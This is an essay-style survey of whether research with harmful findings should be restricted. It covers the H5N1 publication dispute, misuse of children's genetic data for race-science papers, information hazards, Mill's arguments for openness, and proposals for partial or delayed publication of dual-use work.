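# Whether Research With Harmful Findings Should Be Restricted: Censorship, Self-Censorship and Consent

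## What is restricted, by whom, and for what kind of harm

Scientists, journals, funders and governments sometimes hold back research because its findings might harm people, even when the work is sound. The kind of harm they fear varies. In 2011 two research teams, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, submitted papers identifying mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. In 2019 four researchers published an analysis of children's genetic data, which they read as evidence that people of mixed race with more European ancestry are more intelligent, probably for genetic reasons.

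The flu papers raised the possibility of misuse harm, in which someone uses a finding to do harm, in this case by making a weapon. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended against publishing them. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board feared that the full details would help a person, an organisation or a state develop similar viruses.

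The ancestry paper risked group harm, in which a finding, or the public's reading of it, lowers a group's standing or worsens how others treat it. This can happen without anyone building anything. McIntire (2026), in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, counted at least 16 papers on race and intelligence that a circle of fringe researchers had produced from federally held data on children. Racist posts that drew on those papers received millions of views.

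The distinction affects what a restriction can achieve. Someone making a weapon needs the technical details, so an editor who publishes a flu paper's conclusion but removes the mutations withholds at least some of the dangerous information. A claim about a group's intelligence does harm through the conclusion itself, and removing the methods would mostly make it harder to refute. Still, the two kinds of harm can overlap. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, lists both stigma and unintended uses of results among the harms of publication in its *Editorial Principles and Guidance*, and it counts public policies that undermine human rights as one such use. For example, a legislator could harm a group by citing an ancestry study to justify cutting a school's budget.

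Ordinary ethics review deals with harm to the people who take part in a study. Under HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the US health department's rules for research on human subjects, an ethics board must check that a study minimises risks to its subjects and that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. The board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

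In practice boards look somewhat further than that. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a set of recommendations from the department's advisory committee, advises boards to consider only harms that follow directly from the research. In the committee's example, a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders, a board should consider stigma for such families because it is a direct effect, but the chance that politicians will later force them into boot-camp programmes is too speculative. The committee also conceded that research on data that identify no individual usually escapes ethics review altogether, though its conclusions can still hurt a community. Journals have since begun to address such harms. *Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans* (2022), an editorial in *Nature Human Behaviour*, introduced guidance on groups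 that take no part in a study but may be harmed by its publication.

### Dual-use research and information hazards

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but others could use it to cause harm. Nuclear physics is the classic case. Almost any work in the life sciences fits this description, so the US biosecurity board defined a smaller class, "dual use research of concern", as work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply. UKRI, the UK's national research funding body, also covers accidental release in its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk*. That mixes two arguments, because an escaped virus makes people ill whether or not anyone publishes the research. The risk of accidents is a reason to limit the experiment, but not to withhold the paper. The National Academies note that many of the experts who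 objected to the H5N1 work did so simply because they thought it unsafe.

The other common term, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term is broader than dual use because it does not require misuse, so a true finding that lowered a group's standing would qualify. False information does not count. Mainstream geneticists reject the ancestry work as biased and unscientific, and if they are right, it is harmful but not an information hazard. Bostrom sorts the hazards into types, from specific data to bare ideas, but deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits of information, so calling a finding an information hazard is not a sufficient reason to suppress it.

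### Five points at which a limit can fall

Restrictions can apply to the choice of topic, funding, the conduct of the work, publication, or access to the details and data. These restrictions differ in how much people know when they decide, what is lost if they are wrong, and whether they can reverse the decision.

**Topic.** When a researcher drops a question, nobody learns what the study would have found. There is no manuscript and often no record, so no one can check later whether the worry was justified. The researcher can come back to the question, but only if someone remembers it is open. Institutions can also close topics, and they do so more visibly. In the 1770s the French Académie des Sciences announced that it would hear no more papers on perpetual motion machines, and some people protested at the time. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who told that story to the magazine New Humanist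 in 2022, accepts that some bans are warranted but wants them explicit, precise, known to everyone and open to challenge.

Current US policy on pathogens works mainly through funding. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. It counts as dangerous if it could have significant negative consequences for society and it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, including easier transmission, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. Projects that only might produce such an outcome go to an independent review body. The ban covers only federal funding, so institutions that take none are just "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight.

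A funding limit is easy to impose, but it also stops much work that would have turned out harmless or useful. About 40 projects that US agencies had paused in 2025 were to stay paused under the new policy, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网. Roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight of risky pathogen work, told the article's reporters that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the country's response to future outbreaks.

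Governments can restore research funding, but they can't recover the years of research lost without it. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Although the clause on its face forbade only advocacy, the agency took it as a ban on all research into gun violence, and Congress did not clarify the point until 2018. New Humanist puts the loss at 20 years of research.

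**Conduct.** Halting a project under way wastes more than blocking it beforehand, but the decision can be better targeted because the team has some findings to go on. Under the 2026 policy, a lead scientist whose federally funded project may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report such research can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for federal life-science funding. The experiment can resume if the concern proves unfounded, but if it was justified, the team may already have learned the harmful result before the halt.

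**Publication.** By this stage the finding exists, and colleagues may have heard it at a conference or over the phone. The author also has years of work at stake in a profession that rewards papers, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to let the manuscript through. The National Academies therefore thought it unwise to leave the decision until then. The biosecurity board reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, which some people took as a sign that the problem was small and others as a sign that dangerous papers were being missed. The new US policy only invites editors to consider stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review, and ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, disclaims any intention to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

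Publication is distinctive because wrongly printing a paper is much harder to undo than wrongly delaying it. An editor can print a delayed paper the next year, with some harm to the author and to anyone who needed the result, but retracting a printed paper doesn't remove the copies readers already have.

**Access.** Withholding only the details of a finding does the least harm, as long as they stay secret. In 2013 researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic information because they knew of no antidote. Scientists later established that existing antitoxins could block the toxin. In the meantime, the announcement had warned people about the strain, and the decision to withhold the genetic information could be reversed.

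Access controls can fail, as they did with children's genetic data, and leaked data are no easier to recall than published findings. In 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for data from a Philadelphia study, saying he wanted to examine sex differences in brain size and cognitive ability. McIntire reports emails in which a collaborator called that topic "a sneaky way" to obtain data for comparing races. Pesta denies misleading the agency. The NIH suspended his access in 2021, but he could not say for certain whether the collaborator had made a copy, and the group went on publishing work that drew on a second child study. ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* explains that the second study's organisers decided not to tell the families because they did not want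 to draw more attention to the papers.

### What counts as censorship

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define scientific censorship as action that aims to obstruct particular scientific ideas from reaching an audience for reasons other than low scientific quality. An act can meet this definition and still be justified. Suppressing a bioweapon recipe for excellent reasons is still censorship, and Clark and colleagues allow that censorship may sometimes do more good than harm. The definition also distinguishes censorship, which targets ideas, from discrimination, which targets people regardless of their ideas.

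They divide censorship into hard and soft. Hard censorship uses authority, as when a government forbids dissemination, a journal retracts a paper, or a university blocks one. Soft censorship uses social punishment or the threat of it, such as ostracism, public shaming, or double standards in hiring and funding. A head of department who warns a junior colleague that a topic will ruin their career is practising soft censorship, even if the warning is well meant.

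The possible censors are governments, institutions (universities, journals, professional societies and funders), individuals such as reviewers, donors and activists, and researchers themselves. Self-censorship here includes never starting a study. This does not quite fit a definition of censorship as keeping ideas from an audience, because a study that nobody runs has no result to obstruct. Funding bans raise the same problem. Whether limits that scientists agree on among themselves count as censorship is also contested.

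As for motives, Clark and colleagues list five, which can overlap:

- protecting one's own reputation
- raising one's own status, for instance by appearing virtuous
- protecting the researcher from the consequences of publishing
- protecting third parties from the content
- punishing the researcher or controlling the narrative

Clark and colleagues argue that the censor is often another scientist, rather than the dogmatic official of popular imagination, and acts from self-protection or from concern for colleagues and vulnerable groups. Part of their evidence is a database of campaigns against American academics. In 64 cases, scholars targeted their peers' scholarship, and nearly all of those cases involved concerns about harm. This is decent evidence of the reasons people give but weaker evidence of their motives, because few people would admit to trying to damage a rival.

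The definition depends heavily on its clause about low quality. Rejecting a paper because it fails the usual standards is not censorship. The ancestry paper appeared in an online journal that Pesta edited, and it included no measure of the children's socioeconomic circumstances beyond their parents' education. Another editor could have rejected it for that flaw alone, but an editor who simply found the conclusion repugnant could have cited the same flaw. The two editors would differ in how they treated a paper with the same flaw and the opposite conclusion, and authors almost never get to see that.

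Clark and colleagues describe a study by Ceci and co-workers, which found that ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but did not apply them consistently. A justified rejection can also be mistaken for censorship. Some scientists say they were censored for challenging mainstream views on COVID-19, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether they were or whether their papers were just weak. Clark and colleagues propose that researchers audit journals by submitting manuscripts with identical methods and altered results.

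No audit is needed when a journal openly states a moral ground for refusing work. Springer Nature's editors reserve the right, in severe cases, to refuse content that "could reasonably be perceived to undermine" a group's rights and dignities. A refusal on that ground alone is censorship by Clark and colleagues' definition, whether or not it is justified. The Conversation's *New ethics guidance for top science journals* objects to this wording because almost anything can pass for a harm or an affront to dignity, so groups with a political or economic interest could use the guidance against findings they dislike.

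### Where the positions divide

The debate has four main positions. Defenders of openness want researchers to be free to study and publish even when the findings are unwelcome or risky. Others would withhold only findings that could be misused. Some philosophers and scientists call for restraint in research that harms disadvantaged groups, including research that may feed prejudice whatever it finds. On a consent-based view, a limit is legitimate when the researchers it binds, or the people whose data are involved, have agreed to it.

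Writers on restricting research disagree about four questions. Does withholding a finding keep others from getting it, or only delay them? Can anyone predict the harm before publication? Should scientists, journals or governments decide? And how common is self-censorship, and what is lost because of it?

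## The case for open research and publication

Defenders of openness want researchers to be free to study any question and publish what they find, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who would stop them. Most accept rules about how researchers treat their subjects or run their laboratories, but they object to limits on what people may find out or tell others.

The classic defence of this freedom is the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill gave four grounds for letting people express opinions, but he was writing mostly about religious and moral opinions, and only some of his grounds apply well to laboratory results.

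### Mill's four grounds

The first argument for openness is that a silenced opinion may be true. Those who suppress it are sure it is false, but they could be wrong, and they keep everyone else from finding out. Mill distinguishes between trusting a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it and shielding a belief so that nobody can try. He argues that even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if people were not free to question it.

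This argument applies directly when people want to suppress a finding because they think it wrong. It seems not to cover the H5N1 flu papers, which worried the biosecurity board because the results might well be right. But Mill also argues that whether an opinion is harmful is itself open to dispute, and that a censor can be as mistaken about its harm as about its truth. The Californian researchers who withheld details of the new botulinum strain, for instance, turned out to have overestimated its danger.

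A supporter of withholding could reply that a few qualified people can read the details and dispute the danger without everyone else seeing them. Mill discussed a similar arrangement in the Catholic Church, which let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them but kept the books from almost everyone else. He objected that this gave an elite more learning without more freedom, and that in practice nobody could keep writings from the uninstructed once the instructed were reading them. The first objection has little force against withholding a list of mutations, because reading one would broaden few people's thinking. The second is a factual claim, and it applies equally to a journal that sends sensitive details only to approved readers.

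Mill's second ground is that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, which people can recover only by comparing it with the prevailing view. He was writing about subjects "not palpable to sense", so his point applies more to interpretations than to measurements. A study might measure a gap in school results correctly but explain it badly, and an editor who suppresses the paper because of its explanation also suppresses the measurement. Mill's point does not extend to a list of mutations that let a virus spread between ferrets, because such a list is not a partial truth of this kind.

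Mill's third ground applies even if the accepted view is entirely true. People who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it. Mathematics is an exception, because all the argument is on one side. In natural science, another explanation of the same facts is always possible, such as phlogiston instead of oxygen. Nobody understands the accepted theory until they know why the rival fails. In morals and politics, Mill thought, three-quarters of the case for a disputed opinion consists of refuting the alternatives.

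This argument applies to scientific theories, and even better to disputed claims about human groups. To explain what is wrong with the 2019 ancestry paper, such as its thin measurement of the children's socioeconomic circumstances, a student has to read it, not just hear that it is racist. The argument does not apply to technical details, because a student can learn why some flu viruses spread through the air without a list of the mutations that would make H5N1 do so.

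Mill's last ground is that an unchallenged belief loses its meaning and stops affecting how people act. His example is Christians who sincerely profess that the poor are blessed but live by the customs of their class. A belief in racial equality could decay in this way, unlike a belief about the boiling point of water, and a defender of openness might say that it keeps its meaning only if people have to argue for it. Such arguments are hardest on the people whose equality is under discussion, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher has used Mill's principles to argue against research that questions racial equality.

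Mill thought that social stigma silenced people in the England of his day more than the law did, because most of them depended on the goodwill of others for a living. He worried about able but timid people who never follow an argument through for fear of where it might lead, which is self-censorship at the point of choosing a topic. He also denied that truth always survives persecution. Persecutors had often succeeded, he argued, for instance in rooting out Protestantism in Spain and Italy. He thought the only real advantage of a true opinion was that someone would probably rediscover it, perhaps centuries later.

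### Arguments special to science

*Dual dual-use research of concern*, an article on biosecurity and journals, says that papers must contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, because scientific progress depends on independent verification. When methods are shared only with approved readers, no one else can verify the results. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, there was controversy over exactly what the H5N1 experiments had demonstrated, and readers without the methods could have contributed little to it. Selective publication also distorts the record for anyone who later reviews the subject.

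One argument for letting researchers choose their own topics is that no official knows in advance which approach to a problem will succeed, so researchers do better to spread themselves over many approaches than to follow a central plan. A 2025 essay from Freie Universität Berlin goes further and argues that research can hardly achieve its goal of discovering significant truths without freedom from outside influence. The democratic argument is that citizens need facts to judge their government and cannot rely on facts whose production the government controls. For example, the long gap in federal research on gun violence left American voters short of evidence on a policy their representatives were fighting over.

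Bans can also cut off benefits that nobody has foreseen. Marchant and Pope (2009), in *The Problems with Forbidding Science*, give several examples. Two German scientists who experimented on the pancreas in 1889 were studying digestion, and their work led to insulin. In the 1960s, few people would have predicted that research on bacterial enzymes would give biologists the tools to cut and splice DNA. Marchant and Pope admit that harms can be just as unexpected. Ian Wilmut wanted to copy sheep that produced medically useful proteins, and the result, Dolly, brought human cloning closer. The possibility of unforeseen benefits is a good reason not to close a whole field, where nobody knows what the work will yield, but a weaker reason to publish a finished manuscript, whose contents an editor can read even if some of its uses are still unknown.

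Another argument for publication is that people cannot defend themselves against a danger they don't know about. Responding to the biosecurity board in *Ronald Bailey on Scientific Censorship and Avian Flu*, Reason's science correspondent argued that the best defence against bioterrorism is more open science. Supporters of publishing the H5N1 papers thought publication could help manufacturers prepare vaccines against a pandemic strain and help health agencies watch for the dangerous mutations in wild birds and other animals.

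Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, sets out why critics doubted that the research would improve vaccines or surveillance. A natural pandemic strain might differ from the laboratory strains, so vaccines and surveillance aimed at the laboratory strains would be of little use. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani thought international surveillance too weak to detect a pandemic sequence in time. Even early detection might not help much, since the swine flu pandemic had shown how little anyone can do to contain a pandemic strain once it emerges. Given how the vaccine industry works, companies were also unlikely to develop and stockpile a vaccine in advance. These objections don't refute the general argument, but they show that it depends on whether defenders can act on a finding before an attacker can. A software company can often send out a fix within days of learning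 of a flaw, but vaccine makers need much longer, and people then have to be vaccinated.

Defenders of openness also point out that a ban mostly binds people who work in the open. Marchant and Pope cite reports on the Soviet weapons programme indicating that scientists can make plague bacteria resistant to several antibiotics, and another that Russian scientists produced a strain of anthrax that detection tests missed. A rule for universities would not have applied to those laboratories. If open researchers stop, a secret programme can carry on, and fewer people outside it will know what to look for. Secret programmes show that a ban is not enough to keep people safe, but publication could still do harm, because scientists in those programmes read journals too.

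### Problems with legal bans

Marchant and Pope object to laws that forbid a line of research because of the knowledge it would produce, but not to laws about where, when and how people do research, such as those protecting human subjects. Besides the difficulty of foreseeing results, they find four problems with such bans.

One problem with restricting research is that restrictions are hard to enforce. Some prominent embryonic stem cell researchers moved to countries with less restrictive rules, and an international ban that would stop researchers from avoiding restrictions this way is hard to negotiate. Every country on record at the United Nations favoured a ban on reproductive cloning, but the effort failed because they could not agree on whether to ban therapeutic cloning as well. Governments also have limited means of verifying what private laboratories are doing within their own borders.

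Legislators also draft laws badly when they don't understand the science. After Dolly's birth, members of at least 26 American state legislatures introduced bills against human cloning, which they defined in at least 14 different ways. Some of the wording would have outlawed almost all genomic research, or the birth of identical twins. Bills in five states used a definition that fit plant cuttings better than people and did not cover the technique they were meant to prohibit. In 2004, Mendocino County, California, passed a measure on genetically modified organisms that defined DNA as a protein.

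Mistakes like these can last for decades. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, when people thought carcinogens were rare. Scientists later found evidence that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in some animal test at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly refused, and Congress did not update the law until 1996.

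The last problem is politics. Members of Congress attacked a list of federal grants for sexuality research that had already passed peer review. It later emerged that the Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative advocacy group, had compiled the list. Few voters will defend research whose benefits are uncertain and far off, so politicians risk little by attacking it. Moral opinion also shifts, as it did on heart transplants and in vitro fertilisation, which many people once objected to.

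These examples are good evidence that legislatures handle science clumsily, but weaker evidence against a narrow ban on dangerous findings. Most of them concern cloning or sex, where the objection was moral, and the Delaney Clause regulated a product rather than research.

Instead of banning research, Marchant and Pope would first try to control harmful uses of the knowledge, as governments do with dynamite and cars. For dual-use work, they would also consider limits on publication, such as reporting what a pathogen's genome reveals without printing the full sequence. They cite a 2007 draft in which the US biosecurity board listed the options for a risky paper: explain its context, delete sensitive material, delay it, send it only to qualified readers or, in rare cases, not communicate it at all. For research that people find objectionable in itself, they prefer professional codes and the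 disapproval of colleagues, since a scientist can escape a national law by moving abroad but not a bad reputation. Their main example is the guidelines on recombinant DNA that followed the Asilomar conference of 1975.

These tools are more flexible than statutes, but they don't necessarily leave researchers freer. Clark and colleagues call disapproval by peers soft censorship, and Mill thought such disapproval could silence people as effectively as the law. It also lacks some of the law's safeguards. People can read a statute and challenge it in court, but a researcher who drops a topic because peers would disapprove has nothing to appeal.

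### Freedom of research in international law

Freedom of research is also a human right. Article 15 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), in force since 1976, requires states to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". During the drafting, the Soviet Union argued unsuccessfully that research must pursue progressive aims.

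The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, set out what this freedom means in *General comment No. 25* (2020). Under the comment, which is influential but not binding, researchers may define their own aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad, and withdraw from projects on grounds of conscience. States must protect them from undue influence on their judgement. Scientists also have, "in principle", a right to publish their results.

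Article 4 of the covenant governs limits on the right. A restriction must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society, and be compatible with the nature of the right. The committee reads this as a test of proportionality, under which a state must choose the least restrictive measure that would work, and the measure's burden must not outweigh its benefit. It treats rules on the research process, such as those requiring participants' consent, more leniently than limits on content, for which states bear "a strict burden of justification". It applies the same test to bans on research with controlled drugs such as cannabis.

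Article 4 does not list national security among the permitted grounds for restriction, although a sister treaty on civil and political rights lists it as a ground for restricting freedom of expression. Under article 4, a government that wanted to withhold a pathogen paper would have to argue that doing so serves public welfare, which should not be difficult if the danger is real.

This right departs partly from Mill's position, because the committee also expects states to stop private persons and organisations from spreading false or misleading scientific information. That would require officials to decide what is false, a power Mill denied them. The covenant is also of little help in the United States, where many of these disputes arise, because the country has signed but not ratified it. Marchant and Pope considered constitutional protection for research there untested and highly uncertain.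 American scientists rely more on policy, such as President Reagan's 1985 directive that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

### Does the general case cover every finding?

The value of science doesn't make every result worth publishing. The number of grains of sand on a beach is knowledge, but nobody would risk a life to publish it. *Great Expectations* (Evans, 2013) argues that appeals to scientific freedom are not enough to reject censorship of the two H5N1 papers. Anyone who wants them published has to show what those particular results are good for, so the doubts about whether they help with vaccines and surveillance matter a great deal.

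Defenders of openness can answer by defending a general rule of open publication instead of the publication of one paper. Someone has to choose any exceptions to the rule, and that person will be fallible and exposed to political pressure. On this view, the main harm in withholding the details of a few mutations is that it creates an office with the power to withhold the next paper too. This is a better argument than a general appeal to the value of knowledge. But it depends on how censors behave, so it would weaken if a review body built up a record of making few exceptions and choosing them accurately.

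Findings that people consider morally repugnant raise a different difficulty. In *Wissenschaftsfreiheit, Moralische Kritik und die Kosten des Irrtums*, Henning (2023) defends a strict rule that the only admissible question about a scientific claim is whether there is enough evidence for it, and that a conflict with moral ideals is never evidence that the claim is false. Henning still leaves room for moral criticism, and the "costs of error" in the title suggest that people can reasonably ask for more evidence where a mistake would do more damage. A journal could then hold the ancestry paper to a high standard without forbidding its conclusion. But the costs of error vary with the conclusion, so the same methods might pass in one paper and fail in another, which the audit that Clark and colleagues propose would flag as bias.

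### The exception for extreme danger

Most defenders of openness allow some exception. Marchant and Pope would accept a legal ban against the most severe and unavoidable risks, if legislators drew it as narrowly as possible. *Dual dual-use research of concern* has a looser test, under which editors should consider changing or refusing a paper whenever its potential harm outweighs its potential benefit. Mill's exception is narrower than either. In a footnote, he insists that people must be free to argue that killing tyrants is right. He would let the law punish someone for instigating a particular killing only if an overt act followed and was probably connected with the instigation. Under the same rule, the law could not act against publishing research on a pathogen until after an outbreak.

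Mill also had little patience with people who accept free discussion but object to pushing it to extremes. A defender of openness can still make an exception in the spirit of his argument if it covers only instructions. A list of flu mutations, for example, is a means of doing something, and people can still argue about flu research without it, though they will be less well informed. The exception would not cover a claim about a group's intelligence, because Mill wanted open argument to settle whether such claims should be believed. On this reading, openness permits a narrow exception for harm from misuse but none for harm to groups.

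It is uncertain whether such an exception would stay narrow. Reviewers of individual papers have used it sparingly. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) recounts that in 2005 the US biosecurity board quickly supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. In 2011 it asked for the methods to be removed from the H5N1 papers, then reversed its position six months later. The board saw so few manuscripts that it can hardly have suppressed much. But a researcher who had watched the 1918 case could not easily have predicted how the board would respond in 2011.

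Exceptions written as categories have spread further. The US funding policy of 2026, for instance, was expected to delay much tuberculosis research. Outsiders can argue about a published category, but they find it harder to check a decision on a single paper because they cannot see the details that would show whether the paper was dangerous. The committee's test is a partial remedy because, without disclosing those details, a government can be made to state its aim and explain why a milder measure would fail.

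## The case for withholding findings that could be misused

People who favour withholding some findings usually accept the general case for openness, but they argue that a few results would help an attacker more than anyone else, and that scientists should keep at least part of those results out of print. Unlike Mill, they would act before anyone has tried to use a finding as a weapon, because by then the paper will have spread too far to recall.

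### How true information does harm

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what one person passes to another. Five of his types matter for publication, and a family hiding birthday presents can provide a harmless example of each.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the fact that a child's presents are in the blue suitcase in the loft. Bostrom's serious examples are a lethal pathogen's genetic sequence and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. A child who realises that parents buy presents early and hide them at home can find them by searching the house. Similarly, the idea of making a bomb by nuclear fission could alone be enough to guide a capable physicist, and a demonstration that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it.

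An attention hazard comes from pointing at something people could already have known about. If a parent tells children who are hunting for presents that nobody may go into the loft this week, they learn nothing new about the loft, but they will now look there first. A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, as when a boy watches his sister peel back the wrapping paper and learns to do it himself. A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it, as when a child asks for the loft key and gives away that they are looking for presents. In research, Bostrom worries that able scientists may avoid subjects that attract cranks for fear of looking like cranks themselves.

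The distinctions matter because fixing one hazard can leave another in place. Removing the mutations from the H5N1 papers would have dealt with the data hazard, but readers would still have learned that the virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals, which is an idea hazard.

### Why a warning can be dangerous

Pointing out a danger can add to it. Someone who wants to do harm has countless possible methods and cannot investigate them all, so a public discussion that singles out one as especially frightening saves them much of the search. Experts who do a good job of identifying their country's worst weaknesses produce a document that would also be useful to an enemy.

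*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases of attention hazards, in which publicity about a threat encourages others to pursue it. When states publicly repudiated biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that Western powers thought such weapons useful, then developed and used them in the Second World War. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme. In both cases the information came from public alarm about weapons rather than from a scientific paper, and it is hard to know what Japan or Al-Qaeda would have done otherwise. Still, the cases suggest that the risk is more than theoretical.

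Secrecy can also attract attention. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues think that a public row over a paper is particularly harmful because it advertises the finding, tells attackers which approaches experts fear, and rewards scientists who want notoriety or citations. They would therefore rather settle disagreements before the work starts than just before the results are published.

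*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a 2018 essay, deliberately omits citations from a paragraph about hazards that are already public. It argues that each extra link does almost no harm by itself, but that together the links put dangerous details within everyone's reach. As a result, readers cannot easily check the paragraph. Taken far enough, the same reasoning would stop people from discussing which research is dangerous. Bostrom offers little reassurance about this, writing only that "one likes to believe" that studying risks tends to reduce them.

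### Kuhlau's argument for constraints

After the H5N1 dispute, the bioethicist Frida Kuhlau and her co-authors argued that scientists should sometimes limit how far their findings spread. Their argument, which is also part of her doctoral thesis, *Responsible Conduct in Dual Use Research*, rests on four premises.

The argument begins with the claim that scientists bear some responsibility for what others do with their results. The Ethics Blog, which Kuhlau's research centre runs, describes it as tempting to think that researchers advance knowledge and that how people use it is someone else's business. After the attacks of September 11, security officials pressed scientists to accept more responsibility. That pressure doesn't show that scientists are responsible, but there is a good argument that they are. A locksmith who publishes the pattern of a bank's master key shares the blame if a burglar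 uses it. In her thesis, Kuhlau limits this responsibility to harm that scientists can prevent. The duties she considers reasonable include thinking about the possible bad effects of one's research and reporting activities of concern. A scientist could do both and still publish everything, so the case for withholding findings also depends on the argument's other premises.

Kuhlau and her co-authors add that the public need not know about every discovery. This is more plausible for some findings than for others. Voters need research on gun violence to judge gun policy, but hardly any of them would use a list of flu mutations to decide anything. Other scientists, however, need a paper's methods to check the work. So the claim can justify keeping the details from the general public, but keeping them from virologists takes a further argument about how likely the details are to leak.

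The third premise is that uncertainty about the risk may call for precaution. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a mild version of this principle from the Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In publishing, this means an editor can act without proof that publication would lead to an attack. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty should usually make people more careful, because underestimating a serious hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

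The last premise, that the expected benefits of publishing do not always outweigh the potential harm, is hard to deny in general, but people disagree about particular papers. David Relman, a member of the US biosecurity board, voted against full publication of the H5N1 papers. He thought their benefits would be modest, the risks potentially grave, and the means of reducing those risks inadequate, according to The Hastings Center's *The Ethics of Knowledge* (2013).

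Kuhlau and her co-authors conclude from these premises that withholding is right in certain cases, and that it can be temporary or partial. A journal might hold back a toxin's sequence until a treatment exists, or give it only to laboratories working on the treatment. These limits make the conclusion much easier to accept, since many arguments for openness concern the permanent loss of knowledge. Kuhlau and her co-authors also ask scientists to recognise when their work is dual-use, to consider what publishing it might lead to, and to respond when outsiders raise concerns. A scientist can use this advice to decide when to stop and think, but not to weigh the benefits against the harm.

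### Resnik's comparison of the options

David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, reviewed the options in a 2013 article and two later talks. Scientists and governments can publish a finding in full, publish it in part, give the details only to selected readers, publish nothing, or not do the work.

Resnik rejected a ban on publishing the H5N1 papers. He argued that preventing harm is the strongest reason a government can have for restricting a paper, but that nobody could determine how likely or how large the harm from these papers would be, so a ban would have gone too far. He also chose full publication over the seemingly natural compromise of partial publication, mostly for practical reasons. Partial publication would have required a system for giving scientists the missing details, and because the government had funded the research, anyone might have been able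 to get those details through a Freedom of Information Act request.

American policy made partial publication even harder. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* explains that under Reagan's 1985 directive, research was either open or classified. Classifying the H5N1 work was not feasible because the teams had done it in an unclassified setting, and export controls were the only legal way to redact it. Editors who receive such papers have almost always published them in full. They usually ask the authors for more detail about safety and security, and often add an editorial on the work's scientific value.

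These obstacles are good reasons to build a better system, and The Hastings Center reports that Resnik himself wanted one. He called for agencies, editors and scientists to make redaction workable internationally, and suggested that authors tell editors about security concerns when they submit a paper. A 2026 proposal, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, recommends agreed criteria for redacting methods or delaying their publication, and secure databases that give genuine researchers different levels of access and record their use.

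Partial disclosure can also take milder forms. Resnik (2020), in *Balancing Transparency and Security*, lists telling the public the overall result without the details, and publishing in technical journals that few outsiders read. Lewis and colleagues mention a similar approach, in which authors avoid drawing attention to a possible misuse or write in jargon that only specialists follow, but warn that this protection may weaken as the scientific literature becomes more accessible.

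In the same talk, Resnik put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, which is hard to reconcile with the precautionary premise in Kuhlau's argument. If nobody can estimate the risk of misuse, the side with the burden of proof will lose, so assigning that burden may decide the case before anyone has discussed the paper.

Relman thought the debate over publication started too late, and that people should first ask whether scientists ought to do an experiment at all. Not doing the experiment is the only one of Resnik's options that also prevents a laboratory accident, but it leaves everyone without the result.

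### A calculation with invented numbers

One way to compare the options is by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a finding would save 4 lives a year by improving a treatment, but would also add a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. A million divided by 100,000 is 10, so publishing would cause an expected 10 deaths a year and save 4 lives. On these figures, researchers should not publish the finding in full.

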